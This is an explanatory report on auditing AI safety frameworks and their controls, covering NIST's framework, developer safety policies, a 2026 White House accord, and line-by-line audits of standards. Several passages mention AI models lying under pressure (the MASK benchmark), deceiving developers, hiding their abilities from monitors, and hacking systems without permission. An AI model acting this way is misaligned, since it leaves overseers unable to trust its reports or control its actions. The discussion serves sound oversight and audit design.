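# Auditing AI safety frameworks for controls that cannot be implemented

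## AI safety frameworks, controls and audits

An AI safety framework is a document that describes how an organisation should manage, or promises to manage, the risks of artificial intelligence. AI companies, governments and standards bodies write them. Much of a framework consists of controls (also called safeguards or mitigations), which are specific measures meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as testing a model before release or keeping it on servers that thieves cannot easily reach. An auditor reading a framework wants to know whether anyone could carry out these controls, and whether an outsider could tell if they had.

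The wording of a control can make it hard to see that the control cannot be implemented. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risk. Under Measure 3.1 of its *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should have the people, methods and documents in place to "regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". NIST gives no frequency, and no method beyond a reminder to look at factors such as how the system performs in use. A company can therefore satisfy the clause by reviewing incident reports every day or by checking a spreadsheet once every two years. Researchers who audited the framework line by line have criticised the clause.

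Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a vendor who says that it follows the NIST framework. The hospital learns very little from that claim about how soon anyone would notice if the tool began to miss cases. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues more generally that the framework sets no thresholds or decision rules, so an organisation can comply fully and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid.

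NIST had a reasonable basis for leaving the checking interval in Measure 3.1 open. It wrote for organisations of every size and sector, and an interval that suits a hospital would make no sense for a company that recommends films. NIST also warns that its suggested actions are not a checklist, and in a separate clause, Govern 1.5, it has each organisation decide how often to review its own risk management. Measure 3.1 is best read as a template in which each organisation fills in its own interval, so a problem arises when a company cites the framework without doing so. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets deadlines that are easy to check. As Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within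 30 days.

### Who writes frameworks, and whom they bind

An AI developer's safety policy describes how the company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most such policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company says it will require stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can meaningfully help a person with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

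The first AI safety framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the company would halt development. The frameworks are voluntary, and unless a law requires otherwise, each company decides whether it has followed its own and can rewrite it.

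Government frameworks are usually voluntary too, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is explicitly so. Its core groups the outcomes an organisation should achieve under four headings: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (finding the risks in context), Measure and Manage. NIST is now revising the text. Voluntary guidance can still gain legal weight when a legislature refers to it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of Colorado, whose original AI Act recognised the NIST framework as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can let a company escape liability even if the facts alleged against it are true. Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026, but under a similar law a court may have to decide what "regularly" means.

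The Colorado statute gave the same recognition to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Such standards are developed by consensus, and ISO reviews its own every five years (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes overall, and risk management is only one component. Adoption is voluntary, but a company that adopts it can have an outside body certify that it conforms. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), certification depends on governance controls, such as AI policies and internal organisation. Certification is therefore evidence that a company has an orderly process, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

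Some laws require companies to have a framework. SB 53, which FPF's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. In the European Union, the AI Act is binding law, while the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is guidance that companies can sign to help them meet the Act's requirements. SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover but leaves much of the content to the developer, so the developer's own wording becomes its duty. For example, if a company writes that it will "regularly" track risks, it must comply with that wording.

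### From risk to evidence

A control can be understood only in relation to a risk, an objective and evidence. The risk might be that someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology uses a chatbot to produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer then sets an objective, for example that the model should give such a person no meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would. The control is what the developer's staff do to reach that objective, such as running a second model that reads every conversation and blocks dangerous answers. Evidence is whatever would persuade a sceptical outsider, such as logs showing that the filter was switched on and results from tests in which biologists tried to get past it.

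If any link is missing, the others lose most of their value. Without a stated risk, nobody can tell what a filter is for or whether a simpler measure would do. Without an objective, there is no standard for judging whether a filter that stops six attacks in ten has succeeded. A control that leaves no evidence may work, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for it.

Existing frameworks tend to handle some parts of risk management well and others poorly. Ziosi and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management, chiefly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. An organisation that follows those standards first sets the risk criteria it will use to judge whether a risk matters. It then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria and treats the ones it will not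 accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies name concrete thresholds and say what will trigger a test, but often do not explain why a threshold is set at a given level or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards cover the full sequence, but they are often abstract, and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a scientific assessment backed by some 30 countries, describes much the same gap. Developers lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, linking a model's capabilities to that level and choosing safeguards accordingly. In many cases the risk threshold is only implicit, and readers have to infer it from what the company says it will do, such as restrict access or delay a release, because the company has not tied the threshold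 to measured evidence of harm.

The NIST framework does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation should demonstrate that the risk left after its safeguards does not exceed its risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk it says it will accept. Under Map 1.5, the organisation sets that tolerance itself, so a company with a reckless tolerance could satisfy both clauses.

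### Auditing the document, auditing the company, testing the model

People use the word "audit" for several activities with different purposes. In a document audit, the auditor reads a framework to judge whether its controls could work and whether anyone could check them. For the pathogen filter, the auditor looks for who runs it, on which products, and what share of attacks it has to stop. In a compliance audit, the auditor examines the organisation, for example by reading the filter's logs, interviewing the engineers, and checking whether anyone switched the filter off. In model testing, the tester asks the model dangerous questions and reads its answers.

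A good result on one kind of audit is little evidence of a good result on the others. A model can do well in testing even though the company released it before the review its policy requires, and a company can follow its policy exactly and still release something dangerous because the policy had a gap. The document audit also logically has to come first. An auditor checking compliance with "regularly identify and track" must either pass nearly every company or make up a frequency, and a company judged against a made-up frequency can fairly object that it never agreed to it.

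The activities also need different access. Anyone can audit a published document, but a compliance audit requires a company to open its records. This is probably much of the reason outsiders have produced so many more analyses of AI safety policies than inspections of AI companies.

Financial auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Suppose a restaurant requires the first cook to arrive each day to read the fridge thermometer, write down the temperature, and throw out the fish if the fridge is above five degrees. Design effectiveness is whether this rule would protect customers if everyone followed it. It would not if the thermometer hung next to the cold-air vent, or if the fridge warmed up every afternoon while the door stood open, because the fish could then spoil even with a perfect log. Operating effectiveness is whether the cooks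 actually followed the rule over some period. An inspector who finds no entries for the second half of August knows that the rule lapsed, even if its design was sound, and one who finds ninety identical readings in the same pen may suspect that they were made up.

An auditor can assess part of an AI control's design by reading the framework. If nobody is responsible for a control, for example, its design is already inadequate. But to judge whether a filter would stop a determined attacker, the auditor needs results from model tests or from experiments on the safeguard itself. Assessing operating effectiveness always requires records from inside the company that cover a period of time, not just the day of the visit.

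Companies do not seem to do much of this checking themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world.

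### How much outside checking there is

By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced safety policies, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Three months later, in the full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged the effectiveness of these policies uncertain. They accept that a policy can be useful under specific conditions and for risks with a credible pathway to harm. But developers typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike regulators in aviation and nuclear power, and they concentrate on a subset of dangers. Companies have also kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain the trained model.

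In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance "remain limited" because most of the policies were recent, little information about them was public, and no standardised external audit existed.

As of early December 2026 that finding still broadly holds, although governments and companies have promised a good deal of auditing. Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to commission an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, likens the future auditors to the accounting firms that sign off on company finances. Accountants, however, have agreed standards to audit against, while people are still writing the standards for AI. California only this year told a state agency to convene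 working groups on standards for AI auditors, and Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Licensing auditors will also not fix the problem Krywko raised in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, which is that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

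At the federal level, the promises are voluntary. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six developers had signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety policies, are not among the six. In December the signatories added dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. They could also start work a month before the companies have settled the standards that an auditor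 would want to check them against.

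## How to tell an operational control from an aspirational one

Accountants have a rule for deciding whether anyone can audit a thing at all. An auditor who gives an opinion on a factory's emissions or a hospital's waiting times has to judge them against something, which the profession calls the criteria, and the auditor may not take the job unless the criteria are suitable. The international version of the rule is in ISAE 3000 (Revised), a standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2013 for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. Under that standard, suitable criteria have five properties:

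- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps its intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: information prepared under the criteria does not omit factors that one could reasonably expect to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who use the criteria in similar circumstances would measure or evaluate the subject reasonably consistently.
- Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias, as appropriate in the circumstances.
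- Understandability: the intended users can understand the resulting information.

Under the guidance in ISAE 3000, vague descriptions of expectations also do not qualify as suitable criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has a shorter list in its attestation standards, which covers relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Objectivity means freedom from bias, and measurability means that the criteria permit reasonably consistent measurements. These can be qualitative, so neither body requires a number in every clause. An auditor can use the criterion "a doctor with five years' experience in infectious disease reviews each report", because two auditors would mostly agree on which doctors qualify.

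Checking for these properties already exposes many weak controls in AI frameworks. NIST's "regularly identify and track" is not reliable in the accountants' sense because it doesn't specify an interval. A benchmark is not neutral if a company picks it because its model already passes. If a company judges its misuse filter only on English prompts, its criteria are incomplete, which matters to customers who use other languages.

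But the accountants' rule covers only the criteria for judging a control, and a control can have good criteria even if nobody can carry it out. Suppose a developer promises that its filter will block every request for help with a biological weapon, in every language. Any two auditors would agree on how to judge the promise, because a single successful request breaks it. No developer has shown a filter with that record. An auditor could accept the engagement and report a failure every year as though the company had been careless, when in fact it had promised something it had no way to deliver.

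### Five tests

The tests below combine the accountants' rule with two questions it does not settle: whether anyone can do what the control requires, and whether doing it would make a particular harm less likely. No standards body has issued the tests in this form. Most examples again concern a developer's pathogen filter.

A control is *specified* if it includes an actor, an action, a trigger and a deadline. "The safeguards team will retest the filter within ten days of any report that a user got past it" has all four. "Protections will be updated as appropriate" has only a vague action. The passive voice is often a clue, because it lets a writer leave out who is responsible. Vagueness is usually the easiest fault to repair, since somebody in the company probably knows who does the work and just hasn't written it down.

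A control is *feasible* if the technique exists and the organisation can apply it. A large developer can retest its filter with a few engineers and some outside testers. A start-up that rents its model from another company may have no access to the filter, which would make the same control infeasible for it. The start-up could perhaps fix this by negotiating for access. Negotiation would not help a company that had promised to prove its filter has no gaps, because nobody knows how to construct such a proof.

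To be *measurable*, a control needs a pass mark and a valid measure. A measure is valid if a better score goes with more of what the company is trying to achieve. "Specialist testers get a usable answer in fewer than 2 of 200 attempts" has both a measure and a pass mark. The number of requests the filter blocks is a poor measure because it rises when the filter improves, but also when there are more attackers or when the filter starts refusing biology students. For a one-off act, such as appointing someone, the measure can be yes or no. Without a pass mark, an auditor has no basis for failing the company. An invalid measure is harder to spot than a missing pass mark because the company will have a score to show.

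A control is *evidenced* if it leaves records that last until the audit and the company lets an outside auditor examine them. A control that fails this test is unverifiable. For example, a developer that deletes its filter logs after 30 days cannot show an auditor in December that the filter was running in March. Similarly, ISAE 3000 allows auditors to accept a job only if they expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed to support their conclusion.

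Finally, a control is *linked* if it addresses a named risk and there is a plausible account of how it reduces that risk. Encrypting a model's weights makes theft harder but does not stop a customer from misusing the model through the company's own website, so a framework that lists encryption under "misuse" without further explanation has not shown how it reduces that risk. The fault is an unmapped mitigation if the framework connects a safeguard to no risk, and an overclaimed technique if it names a risk but credits a technical method with an effect that the evidence does not support.

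A control is operational if it is specified, feasible and evidenced, so that somebody can carry it out and an outsider can check whether they did. An aspirational control sets a goal but lacks either a present means of reaching it or a test of whether the company has reached it. An operational control may still fail to reduce risk, since a company can carry it out for years without making anyone safer. Published audits of standards often group several of these faults together as "unenforceable control". It helps to separate them, because a company can fix vague wording in an afternoon but may need years of research to make a control feasible.

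These faults differ from a failure to carry out a sound control. To tell them apart, an auditor can imagine a company with capable staff, enough money and a willingness to comply. If even that company would not know what to do, or could not do it, the control is at fault. If it could comply without trouble, the problem is operating effectiveness. This can be hard to judge from outside, as events at OpenAI show. According to Duball, The New York Times reported from company emails that, months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI did not heed staff concerns about the security of its models. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. If OpenAI had a clear written rule requiring those checks, rewording it would not help, and the company needed someone with the authority to stop the test. If the rule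 only called for "appropriate" checks, the executives may not have broken it.

### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes the accord's call for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and notes a vague reference to future "laws or regulations".

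According to Duball, the companies that signed the September accord agreed to adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, alignment being roughly whether the model does what its developers intend. They also agreed to give oversight staff enough power to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems, so an auditor could tell which harm the signatories had in mind. But the accord gave no dates, no measure of alignment and no trigger for action. A company that had done nothing by the end of the year could have said that it was still working on the controls.

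On 3 December the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them the same evening. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeats Semafor's count of "four central goals", but Stan's account of the White House statement lists five commitments. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in xAI's place. The table applies the five tests to the wording of each commitment.

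| Commitment | Specified | Feasible | Measurable | Evidenced | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety, by 31 December 2026 | Partly: no size, powers or duties | Yes | Only whether a team exists | Yes, if the company shows its appointments | Loosely |
| Hire an external auditor, by 31 December 2026 | Yes for the hiring, no for the audit | Yes | Yes: a signed contract | Yes, if the company shows the contract | Only if a useful audit follows |
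| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, by 31 December 2026 | Yes for the announcement, no for the contents | Yes | Only whether it appears | Yes: the announcement is public | Depends on the contents |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, by 31 January 2027 | Partly: "minimum" has no content | Yes | No pass mark | Doubtful: no duty to publish | Depends on the contents |
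| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, by 31 January 2027 | No: the duty is only to aim | Yes | No | A meeting leaves minutes, an aim may not | Indirectly |

The commitment to hire an auditor comes out best, which may seem odd, given that nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. But hiring and auditing are different acts. A contract signed on or before 31 December shows that a company has kept its promise to hire, and if there is no such contract, the company has broken the promise. Nobody needs to see a finished audit to settle the matter. The commitment is operational for the hiring and says nothing about the scope of the audit, who will read it or what happens if it goes badly. Trump himself told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex, according to Duball. If he is right, that casts doubt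 on whether a thorough audit is feasible, but it has no bearing on whether a company can sign a contract with a firm by New Year's Eve. (The rules for the auditors themselves are another gap, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) both press the point. Both writers make their living from such work.)

A company could meet the commitment to form a monitoring team without changing what anyone does. The larger developers already employ people who test their models for dangerous behaviour, and could list some of them as a new team on the organisation chart. The September text was better because it called for oversight staff with enough power to prevent hacking. The December text gives a date but doesn't mention power. An auditor who sees only an organisation chart should record that the team exists and leave open whether it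 can do anything.

The roadmap is a promise to publish a plan. That is easy to verify but has little effect by itself, since each control in the plan will still need testing. Its contents will matter a good deal for linking safeguards to risks. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that the roadmaps are to cover fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. If that is correct, each company will at least have to say which safeguards address which danger, though listing a safeguard under a field does not explain how it works.

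"Minimum internal standards" is the weakest of the dated commitments because the published wording doesn't specify a minimum level. Each company sets its own, so there could be six different minimums, and a two-page memo might count as one. "In place" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the day an executive approves the standards, the day staff receive them or the day staff start to follow them, and those could be months apart. The commitment may still be useful, because once a company has written its standards down, an auditor can compare its conduct with them.

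The commitment on board review has a hedge that the others lack. Directors meet all the time, so feasibility cannot be the reason for "aim to". Perhaps some of the companies had no independent committee and wanted room in case they could not find the members by January. Whatever the reason, a company that holds no meeting can say that it aimed to hold one, and an auditor could hardly prove otherwise. A version that passes all five tests might read:

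> By 31 January 2027, a committee of at least three directors, none employed by the company, will meet to review whether the company has kept each of its commitments under the accord. A week before the meeting, the head of the safety monitoring team will send the committee a written report on every known case since 29 September 2026 in which a model gained access to a computer system without permission. The committee will vote on each commitment, and it may delay the release of a model until the company corrects a failure. By 14 February 2027, the company will publish the date of the meeting, the names of the members present and the result of each vote. If fewer than three members can attend, the company will publish the reason by 31 January and hold the meeting within 14 days.

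The new clause specifies who must do what, and by when, and its last sentence addresses the most likely reason for the original hedge. An auditor can check the published votes against the minutes. The report on unauthorised access ties the meeting to hacking, a risk the accord already names, and the directors could reduce that risk by delaying a release. The numbers are arbitrary, and a company could reasonably argue for five directors or a month's notice. An easily swayed committee could also approve everything in ten minutes, but the meeting record would show this, and an auditor could then say that the review was too superficial to catch anything.

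### Pass marks and moving standards

None of the accord's commitments has a numerical pass mark. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, a company safety policy published in August 2025, did have one. To limit the risk of people losing control of its models, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark.

Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) to separate lying from being wrong. They first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. Then they pressure it to say something else, for example by making it the press assistant of a company with something to hide. They count a lie if the model contradicts the belief it expressed earlier. A model that is simply mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times, which they do not count as dishonest. The dishonesty rate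 is the share of cases in which the model lies.

xAI's control was better specified than most. It had a measure and a pass mark, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the test and get a number that xAI could not dispute. It is much less clear that the measure was valid for its purpose. People would lose control of a model if, for example, it misled its developers about what it was doing, on its own initiative and for its own ends. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when the situation it is given encourages lying. The two behaviours may well be correlated, since a model that lies readily seems more dangerous in both settings. But a model could also lie when a role calls for it and still be open with its developers, or it could do well on the benchmark because it recognises the questions. To defend the measure, xAI would need evidence that models that lie less on MASK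 also deceive their developers less.

The pass mark is a separate problem, because it is hard to think of a reason why the danger should begin at half. Under this rule, a model may lie in 49 of 100 such cases but not in 50. The measured rate is also subject to sampling error. If a test has *n* independent questions and the true rate is *p*, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* at one half and a thousand questions, that is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model whose true rate was 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. A company that wanted to be confident of staying below 50% would have to set its working limit a few points lower.

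The same framework matched measure to risk better for biological and chemical weapons, where xAI said that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This measures the risk fairly directly, since the risk is that the model will answer such queries. An auditor would still want to know how hard the testers tried to get around the refusals, and what the model said when it did answer.

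Controls with no fixed content pose a different difficulty. Some frameworks commit a developer to "state of the art" safeguards. Policymakers often define "frontier" by comparison with today's best models, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". "State of the art" moves in the same way. A developer that met the standard in January might fall short in June without changing anything, if a competitor published a better method in May.

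If a 2023 framework had named specific safeguards, the company might still be using methods that attackers learned to defeat long ago. A standard that changes over time, such as "state of the art", can avoid this problem, so the phrase is worth keeping if the company makes it checkable. At each release, the company could list the methods it currently regards as state of the art, what it compared them with, and the date of its next review, with reviews perhaps every six months. An auditor would then have a dated list to examine.

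A promise to use state-of-the-art methods is always feasible, because some method is always the best available, but that method may still be poor. If every known technique for detecting a certain kind of deception misses half the cases, a developer with state-of-the-art detection will miss half of them too. Keeping the promise shows how a developer compares with its competitors, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

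### Goals and fantasy documents

Much of what people most want AI developers to do is not yet feasible, but frameworks should still be able to mention it. A developer might write, "We do not know how to detect a model that hides its abilities. We will publish what we have learned by June, and until then we will not give any model of this kind access to the internet." The first sentence admits a gap and the second contains two controls that an auditor can check, so a reader can tell what is still only a hope. It becomes a problem when a company describes the same hope as a working safeguard.

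In *Mission Improbable* (1999), a study of how organisations prepare for disasters, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that serve mainly as symbols "fantasy documents". He argues that a plan can guide action when the planners have experience of what they are planning for. The less experience they have, the more the plan serves to persuade regulators, the public and often the planners themselves that someone is in control.

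One of his cases is Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Its contingency plan for Prince William Sound included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in the sound and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. Under the plan, equipment should have reached a spill within about five hours. It took more than twelve, partly because the barge that was supposed to carry it was out of service. Crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

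The late barge was a failure of execution, and a compliance audit the week before would have found it. But Clarke argues that the plan would have failed even with a prompt response, because nobody had ever recovered most of a spill that large from open water. The industry knew how to deal with small spills, and the planners treated a very large one as the same problem on a larger scale, so they could write about booms, skimmers and travel times in convincing detail. In terms of the five tests, the plan was well specified and linked to a named risk, but it failed on feasibility, and the detail made that failure harder to see.

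Clarke's argument holds even if the planners believed in the plan, as people often do in things they have spent months writing. The harm comes from what others do when they rely on it. A state that thinks a spill is manageable will let more tankers through and be slower to ask for double hulls or escort tugs. A goal that is plainly stated as a goal does not create this false confidence.

Calling every untested plan a fantasy would be unfair, because someone has to write a plan before anyone can rehearse it, and even a poor plan may get a company to buy equipment and decide who will answer the phone. It matters more whether the writer is open about the limits of the experience behind the plan. An AI developer would repeat Alyeska's mistake if it tested its monitoring on small models that hide their abilities clumsily and then announced that the monitoring would catch a far more capable model.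 A report of the same test would be useful if the developer added that it did not know whether the result would carry over.

By this standard the White House accord is mostly a statement of goals, and some of its signatories have acknowledged this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same. The roadmaps due on 31 December are more likely to go wrong in Clarke's way, because a timeline makes it easy for a company to put a date beside a technique that does not exist yet. For each entry, an auditor could ask whether anyone has done this before on a model of comparable ability, and where the record is. If there is no record, the entry is a research goal, and the company should label it as one and say what it will do in the meantime.

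## Line-by-line audits of published standards

A few clauses can show how a control fails, but not which faults are common. The best evidence of how common they are comes from audits in which several people read a whole standard line by line and record everything they think is wrong. Computer security researchers developed this method on American security standards, and a later team used it on three AI frameworks.

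### Tax records, payment cards and the electric grid

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) audited three standards that affect almost everyone in the United States. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Publication 1075 sets rules for how public bodies protect federal tax records. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard CIP 007-6 covers the computer systems that run large power networks. Organisations have good reason to follow such standards closely. NERC, for example, can fine a company up to a million dollars a day.

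The six researchers had an average of 14 years' experience in digital security. They assumed that an organisation followed the standard to the letter and did nothing more, then looked for what could still go wrong. They counted security concerns, meaning controls or policies that can lead to poor security when followed as written. All six read the IRS standard independently and compared notes at agreed milestones. Smaller groups then read the other two standards. They dropped any concern that the readers of a standard could not all agree on.

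In a companion paper on the method, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *How to Hack Compliance*, explain how they measured agreement. They made a table with a row for each control and a column for each researcher, and entered 1 if that researcher saw a concern and 0 if not. From the table they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

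An alpha of 1 means the readers agreed on everything, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Researchers usually treat anything above 0.8 as high. The team reached 0.815 on the IRS standard, and 0.801 and 0.797 on the other two, although the two papers differ on which of these last two scores belongs to which standard.

The researchers then gave each concern one of four root causes:

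- Data vulnerability: following the control will expose sensitive information.
- Unenforceable control: nobody can enforce the control as written, so the standard's authors should reword or remove it.
- Under-defined process: the standard leaves out instructions that an organisation needs to carry out the control securely.
- Ambiguous specification: the wording is vague enough for different readers to take it differently, and some of those readings could lead to the wrong action or to none.

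| Standard | Controls | Under-defined | Ambiguous | Data | Unenforceable | All concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 27 | 14 | 37 | 3 | 81 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 46 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 1,239 | 76 | 24 | 45 | 3 | 148 |

Only 3 of the 148 concerns were unenforceable controls, and all 3 were in the IRS standard, Publication 1075. One arises because the standard requires physical protections such as badge-controlled doors and on-site guards, but also lets employees handle tax records at home, where almost nobody has a guard. Inspecting private homes would raise other problems. Stevens and colleagues recommend that the IRS either ban such work until it can verify that the homes comply, or acknowledge that the physical controls do not apply there. Under the five tests, the control is not feasible, and describing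 the guards in more detail would not make it feasible.

Missing detail was far more common. Under-defined processes and ambiguous specifications make up 100 of the 148 concerns. PCI DSS, for example, requires companies to correct the weaknesses that a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) uncovers, but does not specify a deadline or who should do the work. An assessor told the researchers that companies often put the repairs off, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. None of the 21 clauses that the researchers flagged in CIP 007-6 specifies who is responsible for the work. When NERC fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 security violations, it listed confusion over who was responsible for which task as a key problem.

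A few controls were clear and still did harm. The IRS required people to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which any auditor could check, but the rule encouraged them to write the new password down near their desks. PCI DSS has extra audit checks that apply only if a company scans for wireless devices or uses automated monitoring, so a company worried about fines could avoid the checks by doing neither. Stevens and colleagues rated that concern low-risk. Rewriting a control to make it easier to audit would not fix this kind of fault.

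### What the outside experts made of it

Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the 148 concerns. The researchers chose the 49 partly at random but gave priority to serious concerns, so the results do not generalize to the rest. The experts confirmed 36 concerns, having seen the problem in practice. They called another 10 plausible, meaning they had not seen the problem but believed it could happen elsewhere, and rejected 3.

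Confirmation rates differed widely between the standards. For the IRS standard, two compliance officials at New York City Cyber Command, which oversees the city's digital security, confirmed 17 of 20 problems. They had administrator access to a network that holds tax data and could look for the problems there, so this is the strongest evidence in the study. A PCI expert confirmed 18 of 20. For the electric grid standard, CIP 007-6, the expert confirmed only 1 of 9, called 7 plausible and rejected 1. He had helped write many of the NERC standards and said he could not judge this one alone because other documents in the series cover some of its gaps.

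His objection applies to any audit of one document in isolation. Stevens and colleagues had already discarded 11 possible concerns about the IRS standard because a later section of the same document supplied the missing detail. An auditor who reads only that document can't tell whether a companion document supplies other missing details. The researchers also judged problems in the IRS and NERC standards to be more likely than the experts did.

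One of the two concerns that New York officials rejected was that Publication 1075 does not define the names of a taxpayer's spouse and children as personal information. The officials rejected it because the city always encrypts entire tax records. That is more careful than Publication 1075 requires, so another agency could follow the publication and leave the names exposed.

Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 security professionals in essential services, and 37 said their organisations had added measures beyond what they thought the standards required. Only 10 believed that compliance was enough for even baseline security. A concern in a line-by-line audit therefore shows what a standard permits, and most organisations may well do better. But the NERC expert had audited power facilities that did only what the standard required.

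Some of the findings led to changes. The PCI council's draft of version 4 included the team's recommendation to protect the whole network rather than only the part that holds card data. The IRS sent only automated replies to nine attempts to contact it over three months.

### The same method on AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), by researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada, reports a similar audit of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two other AI documents. One is the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a 2020 checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems. The other is the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

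Five outside researchers recruited for the study read the documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. Their alpha scores were 0.88 for the NIST framework, 0.90 for ALTAI and 0.84 for the UK toolkit. Four experts then reviewed a subset of the findings, again prioritizing the serious ones, and a finding was kept if at least three experts accepted it. The experts averaged about 65 minutes each. The final list has 136 concerns, sorted by the same four root causes.

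| Framework | Under-defined | Ambiguous | Data | Unenforceable | All concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 32 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 78 |
| ALTAI | 19 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| UK toolkit | 9 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 33 | 31 | 12 | 136 |
| Share of total | 44% | 24% | 23% | 9% | 100% |

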